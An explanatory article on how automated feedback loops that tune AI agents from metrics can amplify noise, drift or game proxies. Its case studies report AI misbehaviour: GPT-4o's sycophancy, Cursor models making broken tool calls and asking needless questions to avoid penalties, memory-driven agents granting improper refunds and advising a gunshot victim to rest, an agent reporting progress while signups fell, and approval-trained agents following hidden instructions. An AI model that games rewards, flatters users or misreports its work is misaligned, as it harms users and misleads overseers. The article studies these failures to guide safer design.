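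When the process is stable, the weekly chance errors are independent and there is no delay, correction multiplies the variance of the metric by 2 / (2 − *g*), according to Wang and He, who take the result from earlier work by Ingolfsson and Sachs. Each update puts a share *g* of that week's chance error into the policy and leaves a share 1 − *g* of what earlier updates put there. In the long run, the true satisfaction rate, which used to be constant, has a variance of *g* / (2 − *g*) times the sampling variance. Adding the sampling variance itself gives the formula.

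A gain of 0.2 adds 11% to the variance, a gain of 0.5 adds a third, and full correction doubles it. With full correction, the true rate typically varies by 2 points, as much as the measurement error the company was trying to correct. If the ratings are a week late, the variance grows further, to 1.6 times its original level at a gain of 0.5 and 6.9 times at a gain of 0.9.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the effect by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, an experiment he credited to Lloyd Nelson. The marbles scatter even if nobody touches the funnel. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, summarises what happens under four rules:

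| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leave the funnel over the target | Stable scatter |
| After each drop, move the funnel from its current position to offset the last miss | Stable, but with more scatter |
| After each drop, set the funnel as far from the target as the last miss, on the opposite side | The scatter "explodes" |
| Place the funnel over the last drop | The marbles move further and further from the target |

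Moving the funnel from its current position is full correction, so it doubles the variance. Under the last two rules, the variance after *n* drops is *n* times the original, so the hundredth marble typically lands ten times as far from the target as it would with a fixed funnel. An agent loop would resemble the last rule if it treated each week's outputs as the standard for the next. A prompt optimiser does something close to this when it uses the agent's latest answers as its model answers without checking them.

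Deming called such adjustments tampering. The Deming Institute's examples include changing an organisation's policy based on the latest employee satisfaction survey. A job that resets a threshold based on last week's customer ratings is similar. OpenAI's tutorial loop is more extreme because it rewrites the prompt after a single failed summary.

*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes a classroom demonstration with a toy catapult. The control limits, which mark the range expected from chance, were 11.1 inches apart when students left the settings alone and 28.1 inches apart when they adjusted the catapult to hit 80 inches. The average distance moved slightly closer to the target, from 82.1 to 78.9 inches. Simple improvements, such as holding the catapult steady and using the same release each time, narrowed the gap between the limits to 8.9 inches. The demonstration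 was small, and students could change several settings at once, so the size of the increase in variation means little, but theory does predict an increase.

A loop that monitors many metrics has more chances to react to noise. If a company tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With weekly tests, it would get one false alarm a week on average. Under AWS's planned arrangement, where an alarm starts the drafting and testing of a new prompt, false alarms would trigger this process most weeks even if the agent's performance hadn't changed. Real metrics tend to move together, which bunches the false alarms into fewer weeks without changing their average number.

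Factories use control charts to decide when a result is unusual enough to investigate, usually with limits about three standard errors either side of the average. For 20 independent metrics, these limits cut the chance of any false alarm in a given week to about 5%, but real problems also take longer to detect. If satisfaction fell from 80% to 78%, a chart based on 400 chats a week would take about 44 weeks on average to cross the limit, compared with about two weeks for a fall to 74%.

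### When correcting helps

Deming's warning applies to stable processes, and many processes aren't stable. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* (2001) confirms his claim by theory and simulation when successive results are independent. It also describes processes whose averages shift over time, where feedback adjustment has produced real improvements. Macgregor (1990) objects more strongly in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, arguing that in industries that run continuous processes, the conditions under which adjustment backfires are uncommon and active control has worked very well for decades.

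Agents probably fall somewhere in between, because their users and underlying models keep changing. Suppose that, without correction, the true satisfaction rate typically moves up or down by 1 point a week, and the measurement error is still 2 points. After 25 weeks, the rate would typically be 5 points from where it started. With no delay, the best gain is 0.39, which keeps the typical error to 1.6 points. The typical error is 2.2 points with full correction and 2.3 with a gain of 0.1, so correcting too little here leaves about as much error as correcting too much.

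A low gain corrects a steady trend less fully. Wang and He's analysis implies that under constant drift, a loop settles off target by the weekly drift divided by the gain. If satisfaction would otherwise fall 1 point a week, a gain of 0.2 leaves it permanently 5 points below target. This is a good reason to find the cause of the drift, which may be something that moving a threshold can't fix, such as an outdated product manual.

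### Updates that change their own evidence

A policy can also change what customers do, and so change the data the company uses to compute the next update. This is called a performative effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers likely to default. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, which seems to confirm the prediction.

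Suppose the support company forecasts the percentage of customers who will ask for a person, θ, and schedules staff to match. More staff means a shorter queue, which encourages more customers to ask. With a forecast of zero, 10% would ask anyway, and each extra point in the forecast adds ε points to the real figure. If the company sets each week's forecast to the previous week's result, then:

θ(t+1) = 10 + ε × θ(t)

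With ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 10% rises to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and approaches 20%. With ε = 1.2, it rises from 10% to 22%, 36.4%, 53.7%, 74.4% and 99.3%. Under the formula, the second forecast would rise without limit, but in a real company it would stop at 100%, when every customer was asking for a person.

At 20, the forecast is performatively stable: if the company retrains on the data that the forecast helped to produce, it gets the same forecast back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a point like this if

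sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data shift for a given change in the model's parameters. The other two terms describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Smoothness is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Strong convexity is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A strongly curved loss has a sharply defined best model, so a small shift in the data doesn't move that model far. For squared error, the smoothness and convexity terms cancel, so the condition is that ε is below 1, as in the forecasting example.

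The value on the left side of the condition also limits how slowly the model can converge. If it is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point, but if it is 0.95, each retraining may remove only a twentieth of that distance.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of the assumptions is dropped. One of their examples uses a threshold. Suppose a model predicts the chance that customers will complain, and staff phone them if it is 50% or more. In the extreme case, a call always prevents a complaint and customers who get no call always complain. After a week of calls, the data contain no complaints, so the retrained model predicts 0% and the calls stop. The next week, every customer complains, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The predictions keep alternating between 100% and 0% for as long as the company retrains on only the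 latest week's data.

This happens because a tiny change in the prediction around 50% switches the treatment of every customer. Moving the Monday job's threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 has a smaller effect because it affects only the chats that score between those values. A cutoff is most dangerous when many cases are close to it, or when one prediction determines how a company treats a whole group.

### Making strong feedback settle

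Three papers from 2026 look for ways to stabilise retraining when a model's influence on its data is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that partly depend on something the model can't affect, such as the 10% of customers who would ask for a person anyway. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. Adding a penalty, δ, for large predictions changes the forecasting rule to:

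θ(t+1) = (10 + ε × θ(t)) / (1 + δ)

The forecast settles whenever the size of ε is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty will make it settle however strong the feedback is. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, it settles at 33.3, but that forecast leads 50% of customers to ask for a person. With δ = 2.4, it settles at 4.5 and 15.5% ask. Both forecasts are stable but too low. The company's choice of penalty changes both the forecast and the share of customers who ask for a person.

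Hardt argues that retraining recovers the ranking of alternatives rather than their absolute values. That could be enough for an agent choosing which help article to recommend, provided the feedback is equally strong for each article. If it isn't, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, if two articles have stable signals of 10 and 8 and feedback of 0.2 and 0.8, Hardt's formula with a penalty of 0.5 gives them final scores of 7.7 and 11.4, which puts the worse article first.

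Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the runaway forecast, the first two increases are 12 and 14.4, and dividing the second by the first gives ε, which is 1.2. A company could therefore detect a runaway loop after two updates. However, noise would make the estimate less precise, and the method fails if customers' behaviour is changing for other reasons.

Fresh outside data can also stabilise a loop. Hardt analyses language models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's data is real, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round, so it halves in about seven rounds. Keeping all the earlier data makes progress much slower. With the same one-tenth share in each new batch, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results are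 relevant to agents whose memory or weights come from their own transcripts, though the analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, instead let the operator choose at random among several models, so that no single model has to be stable. Their method can use any "no-regret" algorithm, which updates a model so that its average loss over time is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that choosing at random among the models the algorithm produces is stable, however people respond to the predictions. Stable here means that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that this random choice produced.

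Retraining on the whole history instead of the latest week is one such algorithm for squared error. In the complaints example, the predictions would then go 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, and on towards 0.5. The model converges, but its prediction keeps falling on alternate sides of the cutoff, so staff still phone customers one week and not the next. A chart of the model's parameters could therefore look stable while the policy keeps switching.

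The same two researchers addressed the number of deployments the method needs in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). They point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but only be able to deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm finds a stable mixture in roughly *n* × log(1/*a*) deployments, where *n* is the number of parameters and *a* is the permitted error. They prove that, when *a* is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. That number is practical for a handful of thresholds, but a model with thousands of parameters would need thousands of deployments.

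Farina and Perdomo call the early requirement that models influence people only weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". As evidence, their other paper cites data from Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff that decides which students get extra help. Removing the requirement is therefore a real advance, but their proofs still assume numerical parameters and a convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss. A loop that rewrites prompts has neither, so none of these results guarantees that it will settle.

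### Actions that disappear from the data

Hardt's language-model results hold only if every relevant context remains represented in the training data. An automatic policy loop can easily violate a similar condition, because an agent that stops taking an action also stops collecting evidence about that action.

Suppose the support agent normally refunds customers for damaged goods, which satisfies 75% of them. The company tries sending replacements to 20 customers, with a rule that keeps whichever action has the higher satisfaction rate. Replacements would satisfy 80% on average, but there is about a one-in-five chance that no more than 14 of the 20 customers are satisfied. If that happens, the trial shows a rate of 70% or less and the agent goes back to refunds. Because it sends no more replacements, their measured rate never changes, and every later customer with damaged goods gets the worse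 option.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. If replacements were worse than refunds but did well in the trial, the agent would keep sending them, and new ratings would soon reveal the error. Overestimates therefore tend to disappear while underestimates persist, so in a loop of this kind, the estimates for actions the agent has stopped taking gradually become too low. A longer trial reduces the risk of wrongly abandoning replacements, but with 100 customers it is still nearly 9%.

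A decision to stop using an action can be correct at first and later go out of date. An agent may handle warranty disputes badly in March and well in June, after its supplier has updated the model. If the company has sent every warranty dispute to staff since March, its log has no record of the improvement. The off-policy methods described earlier can't help, because they need overlap, and the log has no recent cases that the agent handled. To detect such changes, the company has to keep trying the abandoned action on a small random share of cases, and accept that some customers will get what currently looks like a worse result.

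### Rising scores and growing risks

Some agents include a controller that decides how much computation to use on each request, for example whether to reason for longer, call a tool or pass the request to a larger model. Companies usually tune these controllers on past requests, using a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes computation. "Meta-policy overfitting" is a proposed name for an update that improves this score on past requests but increases the risk on high-stakes requests in the next period.

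The idea comes with a toy model. Requests are either easy or high-stakes, and the controller gives each one a little computation or a lot. Extra computation helps slightly on easy requests and greatly on high-stakes ones. At first, only 1% of requests are high-stakes, so the tuning favours a controller that saves computation on anything that looks easy. Adversaries then notice which high-stakes requests get little computation, and send more of them:

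new high-stakes share = old share + *b* × (share of all requests that are high-stakes and get little computation)

Here *b* measures how strongly the adversaries respond, and the share can't exceed 100%.

Here is how this could develop, using invented numbers. Suppose that switching from little computation to a lot raises the agent's accuracy from 95% to 96% on easy requests and from 60% to 95% on high-stakes ones. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus 3 points times the share of requests that get a lot of computation, and *b* is 5. Two updates raise the share of easy requests that get little computation from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, but the controller can't perfectly tell easy requests from high-stakes ones.

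| Week | High-stakes share of requests | High-stakes requests given little computation | High-stakes failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 30% | 23 |
| 3 | 3.75% | 60% | 98 |

The first update raises the score by 0.53 points and the second by 0.15, measured on the previous week's log. Both updates would pass an offline test, yet high-stakes failures rise more than elevenfold. Part of the increase comes from the controller's mistakes, which raise the failure rate on high-stakes requests from 8.5% to 26%, and the rest comes from the adversaries.

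In this version, the problem eventually shows up in the log. By the third week, high-stakes requests are common enough that returning to the second week's controller would improve the score. After switching back, the company would still have 232 high-stakes failures per 10,000 requests in week 4, because 15% of requests would now be high-stakes. The score can keep rising while the risk grows only if the failures are left out of it, for example because the harm is discovered months later or graders miss it.

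The argument is conceptual, and no measurements from a deployed agent support it. It does suggest a simple check: set aside a small sample of requests that nobody uses for tuning, and track failures on the high-stakes ones separately. A company could also set a minimum amount of computation for requests it knows to be high-stakes, so that reduced computation on other requests can't outweigh them in the score.

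### Settling on a bad policy

A loop can meet every stability condition and still settle on a poor outcome. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a performatively stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence on the data. They prove that the two are close when that influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved. However, the loss in their theory usually measures prediction error. In the staffing example, the forecast of 20% is perfectly accurate, but the company might much prefer a policy under which only 12% of customers need to ask for a person.

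Confounding can lead a stable loop to the wrong threshold, as the Monday job shows. Suppose confidence scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, staff ratings average 4 at every score, and the agent's rating is 1 + 4 × the score. At the initial threshold of 0.60, the agent keeps the easier chats and averages 4.2. Because the agent leads by 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, the job lowers the threshold to 0.58. With a gain of 0.2 and no delay, the threshold then falls smoothly to 0.50, where the agent also averages 4 and the job stops changing it.

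The dashboard now shows no gap, but the average rating across all chats has fallen from 4.08 to 4.00. On chats scoring between 0.50 and 0.75, the agent averages 3.5, while staff would average 4. If ratings were all that mattered, the best threshold would be 0.75, the score at which staff and agent would do equally well on the same chat, and the overall average would be about 4.13. The job instead finds the threshold at which the agent's average rating on its chats equals the staff's average on theirs. With a smaller *k* or more ratings, the threshold would approach 0.50 more smoothly but still stop there.

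## What happens when the metric becomes the target

Suppose the support company fixes the faults described so far by running randomised tests to measure how a change affects its ratings, and by updating slowly enough for the loop to settle on the policy with the highest average rating. It is still maximising ratings, but its goal is to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost. A rating is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the operator cares about. If the agent refunded every customer, ratings would almost certainly rise, and a randomised test would correctly show that the refunds caused the rise, but refunding everyone would still be a bad policy.

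This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. When nobody is acting on a metric, it may move mainly because service gets better or worse. But an optimiser keeps any change that raises the metric, and improving service is only one way to raise it, and often the hardest.

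### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from picking the highest score. A high score usually reflects real quality plus luck in measurement, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks. Suppose an optimiser generates 20 prompts whose true satisfaction rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the company tests each on 100 chats, with a measurement error of about 4 points. On average, the top prompt will score 7.7 points above the mean, but its true advantage will be about 0.45 points. It is still the best choice on the evidence, but a second test on new chats would show how small the gain is.

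The damage from selecting on a metric depends on how large the metric's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. A bug that marks every chat as resolved causes this kind of error, because a prompt that triggers it will outscore any prompt that only gives good answers.

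Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the policy outside the range in which the relationship between the metric and the goal was observed. Suppose the agent's answers have always been between 50 and 100 words long, and it resolves 69% of problems with 50-word answers and 76% with 100-word answers. A quality score based on that pattern would give extra points for every extra word. But if the true resolution rate is 60 + 0.2*w* − 0.0004*w*², where *w* is the number of words, it peaks at 85% with 250 words and falls back to 60% with 500, while the score keeps rising.

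Causal failure occurs when an optimiser acts on a confounded correlation between the metric and the goal. Chats in which the agent links to a help article may go well because the company has articles for all the easy problems. Adding a link to every answer would then raise the share of chats with links without solving more problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. An agent could also manipulate the metric directly, for instance by asking for a rating only after the customer says thank you.

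In adversarial failure, someone else responds to the metric. If the agent offers a refund whenever a customer threatens a one-star rating, customers will learn to make the threat, and it will stop being a sign of real dissatisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

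*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't seem to match Goodhart's original law. Real cases also tend to mix the four categories. The distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a retest on fresh data corrects for an option that won by chance, but not for customers who change their behaviour after the test.

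### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

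OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers.

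Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety tests and a small A/B test, and had experienced staff try the model by hand. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the hands-on testers explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to act on the favourable results despite the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

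By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to offer an optional "alpha" phase to users willing to give direct feedback, give hands-on testing more weight, and explain known limitations in release notes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

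The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in the test as well. An automatic rule that released every update with good evaluation and A/B test results would have released this one. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the ratings because OpenAI published no experiment that separates the new reward from the other changes.

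### A reward for one personality spreads goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a much less harmful case, a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming.

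The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and came disproportionately from users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that contained them.

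OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was on, but during training, mentions of creatures without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for later training, so training on text that the reward had favoured could reinforce the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is a performative effect, because the deployed reward changed the data that shaped the next model.

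OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex. People noticed the problem by reading the output; no evaluation score or training metric had flagged it.

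In both episodes, the metric was a training reward and people ran the release process. The episodes therefore show what optimising a metric can do to a model, but are weaker evidence about automatic policy loops.

### Agents that learn from ratings

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a loop that is closer to fully automatic. It collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of its coding agent, Composer, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It can release a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data-science newsletter, each candidate first goes through test suites meant to catch regressions. daily.dev, summarising Cursor's own post, reports that users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. It also reports that models learned to avoid negative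 rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied the refund problem in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call it "misevolution" when an agent that modifies itself drifts into undesirable behaviour. In one experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. Another AI model scored and commented on each reply, and the feedback went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries.

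The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In the previous section's terms, this loop had a very high gain, since a single rating changed how the agent handled later requests.

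In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the agent's memories themselves, which gave them more control. The memories defined a chat as successful if the customer's satisfaction score was at least 90 out of 100, and listed each action's past success rate, which was 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. This was in effect a small dashboard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to set its own policy. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the model refunded their latest order and cited the two percentages as its reason.

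Shao and colleagues tested seven models on ten such service cases each. An AI judge found between eight and ten inappropriate responses per model, and human judges' counts differed by at most one. With no memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. In finance, the number of inappropriate responses ranged from zero to nine per model, perhaps because some models recognised that they were being asked to help with something illegal or dangerous. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe steadily. Its memory listed a 1% success rate for recommending the emergency room, because earlier patients had complained about false alarms. The researchers point out that patients who come to serious harm after bad advice often can't leave a rating, so the worst outcomes would be missing from such data.

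Adding one instruction, to treat memories as references and decide independently, reduced the agents' average unsafe rate across all four subject areas from 71.8% to 51.4%. This is a useful gain, but more than half the responses were still unsafe.

These experiments show that a misleading success rate can override a model's ordinary judgment, but they don't show how often this happens in real companies. The hand-written success rates were extreme, and the 100-round run used simulated customers and tested only one model. The paper also prints a scoring prompt from a different test, about a salesperson who lies, so readers can't check what the refund run rewarded. All the models are now more than a year old. A more recent study, *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), found a related problem in personal agents. Agents that learn from users' approval became easier to mislead with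 instructions hidden in outside content.

### Agents that mistake stagnation for progress

Some loops have no customer ratings and let an AI model decide whether a change was an improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a web app's signup pages to attract more signups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated signups from the pages' size, text length, number of steps and whether they had a clear call to action. Park and Choi kept the agent and the task the same and varied only how the loop decided whether to keep each change.

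| What decided | Accepted changes that failed to raise signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI model that read the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated signup count | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The figures are averages over three runs of six cycles, starting from 33.3 signups. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. In one run, three good changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added social proof, an email field and a testimonial, all of which are standard advice for such pages. Signups fell to 91, but the agent kept reporting progress.

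The stronger model was instructed to be critical and to reject changes by default. It was more selective, but four of the nine changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected three of the eight that helped. It could read the pages but had no evidence of how users would respond to them. On another task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements checkable in the files, the same model accepted no unproductive changes. A better judge may therefore be enough when the text it reads contains the evidence of success. Park and Choi also found that the signup gate worked about as well when the agent learned only whether its change had passed, with an average of 110.0 final signups.

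The signup count was itself a proxy. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step, and signups rose by 7. The AI judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified signups. The study counted the rejection as a mistake, but it would probably have been the right decision for most real companies.

This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement. The researchers set the simulator's weights, which determine how often plausible edits do harm, so the percentages don't apply to real websites. Simulated signups also responded to changes instantly and without noise. With real data, a rule that keeps every change with a positive result would often keep changes that only looked good by chance.

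Park and Choi's work was motivated by an agent loop that ran on a live consumer website for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop judged each cycle by whether it produced a new way of analysing the problem. All 57 cycles it evaluated passed, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. There was no comparison group, but the case is a clear example of a loop meeting its target without improving the site's results.

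### How far better metrics help

One reply is that these companies and researchers simply used bad metrics. LinkedIn's customer-support agent offers the best evidence for this view. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, usually run weekly, that combines and alters prompts and keeps those with the best evaluation scores. It treats business rules as fixed constraints, so a prompt that breaks one is rejected whatever its score. New versions must pass offline checks before a staged release, and the system can restore the old version if the new one fails on guard metrics, which the loop doesn't try to raise but must not let deteriorate.

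In a two-week randomised test, the share of customers who resolved their issue without staff rose by 9.0 percentage points for questions and 4.8 for cancellations, and routing accuracy rose by 30.6 points. The new system also changed how the agent searched for information, so the test can't isolate the effect of the prompt loop. It does show that a system with an optimiser can beat a hand-written prompt on live traffic.

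LinkedIn's team also checked its evaluator against human labels on 100 chats. The evaluator agreed with people 87% of the time when it scored qualities such as relevance and grounding in the retrieved articles separately, but only 67% of the time when it gave a single overall score. Separate scores also allow a veto. Suppose a generous agent scores 98 for ratings and 50 for following refund rules, while a careful one scores 80 and 100. If ratings count for 80% of a combined score, the generous agent wins by 88.4 to 84. If the company requires at least 95 for following the rules, it rejects the generous agent. *AgentX* (2026), a system for improving industrial recommenders, uses guard metrics as vetoes after a live A/B test.

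Suitable guard metrics would probably have caught most of the failures above:

| Failure | How it came to light | A guard metric that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testers' unease, then use after launch | Score on a sycophancy test |
| Goblins | Complaints from users and staff | Change in word frequencies between models |
| Unjustified refunds | Test queries and logs | Share of refunds that broke the rules |
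| Unverified signups | An AI judge's objection | Number of verified signups |

The refund and signup metrics are obvious enough that a careful company would have them from the start. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it. The goblins are the hardest case, because a word-frequency check would flag many harmless changes and someone would still have to notice which ones mattered. Adding metrics helps with failures that people can anticipate, but it also causes more false alarms.

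Repeated optimisation also makes guard metrics less protective. A guard test that misses a harmful change 10% of the time works well for a company that proposes one such change a year. But if a loop tries 20 different harmful changes, and the test's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. The loop will then keep that change if it also has the best score.

Held-out evaluation, which tests the agent on cases the optimiser never used, is good at exposing a prompt that fits its test cases too closely, and it would correct the 7.7-point gain in the earlier example. But it can't expose a flaw in the scoring itself, because the new cases are scored the same way. Refunds would win high ratings from new customers too. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same point about research agents, whose shortcuts can score well on held-out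 data. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore asks for evidence of quality independent of the score, whether the optimiser changes a model's weights, selects among its outputs or rewrites its prompt. The support company, for example, could check a month later whether customers had to write in again about the same problem, and not let the optimiser use that figure.

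Even a good metric can go out of date. *G-CAST* (2026) compared three ways of handling the reward for shopping agents that developers retrain as tasks change: leaving it fixed, updating it once, and updating it repeatedly with a validation test before each change. Repeated updates did better in later rounds, which the paper attributes to keeping the reward valid for the agent's current tasks, not to making the reward larger. A company that follows this approach has to test changes to its metrics as well as changes to its agent.

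## Labelling claims by the evidence behind them

On a dashboard, the 18.3-point gap between staff and agent would look much like the result of a randomised test, and neither a manager nor a scheduled job could determine from the numbers alone which of the two can justify moving the threshold. A claim label is a tag that records the kind of evidence behind a finding and the uses that evidence can support.

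No standard defines claim labels for agent metrics, but a company can build a workable set from distinctions that epidemiologists and statisticians already use.

### Description, prediction and causal inference

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into three tasks. Description summarises data, for example by counting how many patients have diabetes. Prediction uses some features of the world to estimate others, such as a woman's chance of having a stroke next year. Causal inference estimates what would happen under a different course of action, such as whether starting a statin would lower that chance.

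Analysts can check a prediction against what happened, but they can't check a causal estimate from a log this way because the log doesn't record what would have happened under a different choice. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Among babies with a low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, so an analyst who adjusts for birthweight could conclude that smoking protects them. The adjustment is a mistake because smoking itself affects birthweight, but the analyst can't learn this from the data and has to know already how the factors are related. A randomised test needs much less of this knowledge, which is a good reason to label its results separately from causal estimates based on logs.

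*EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide for biologists, lists association as a fourth task. For an agent, one label can cover both association and prediction, since both rely on patterns that may not hold after its policy changes.

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) also separates causal inference from decisions. The aim of a decision is to minimise expected loss, which depends on the resources an action uses as well as its effects. A label can only rule out uses that the evidence doesn't support, so it can't settle whether handing over every support chat is worth the extra work for staff.

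### The four labels

| Label | Evidence required | Wording allowed | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A count or average from a defined set of records | "Satisfaction was 77.2%" | Reports and alerts |
| Associational | A comparison or prediction, with its margin of error | "Is associated with", "tends to go with" | Forecasts while the policy stays the same; opening an investigation; choosing what to test |
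| Causal, by adjustment of logs | A list of confounders, measured before the agent acted; a check for overlap; a sensitivity analysis | "We estimate that X would raise Y, if we have missed no important confounder" | Proposing a randomised test, or a small change that is easy to reverse |
| Causal, by randomised test | A record of random assignment and an analysis planned in advance | "X raised Y among the customers tested" | Supporting a change for similar customers |

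An associational finding can therefore start an investigation but can't justify a policy change by itself.

The wording column needs a list of verbs to avoid. *Watch your language*, a review of 200 observational studies in veterinary medicine, found that 110 used "increases" or "decreases" causally in their main text and 81 used words such as "affects". A company could ban these words from associational findings, along with "drives" and "leads to". The list has to allow for context, because "satisfaction decreased in March" is a description, while "handovers decrease satisfaction" is a causal claim.

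### Three findings from the support agent

A label also needs some details to travel with it when someone copies the finding into a slide or a message. Suppose the company's log of 1,000 chats covers one week in March. The company later runs the randomised test described earlier, in which staff satisfy 410 of their 500 customers and the agent satisfies 360 of its 500. Three findings about handovers would then look like this:

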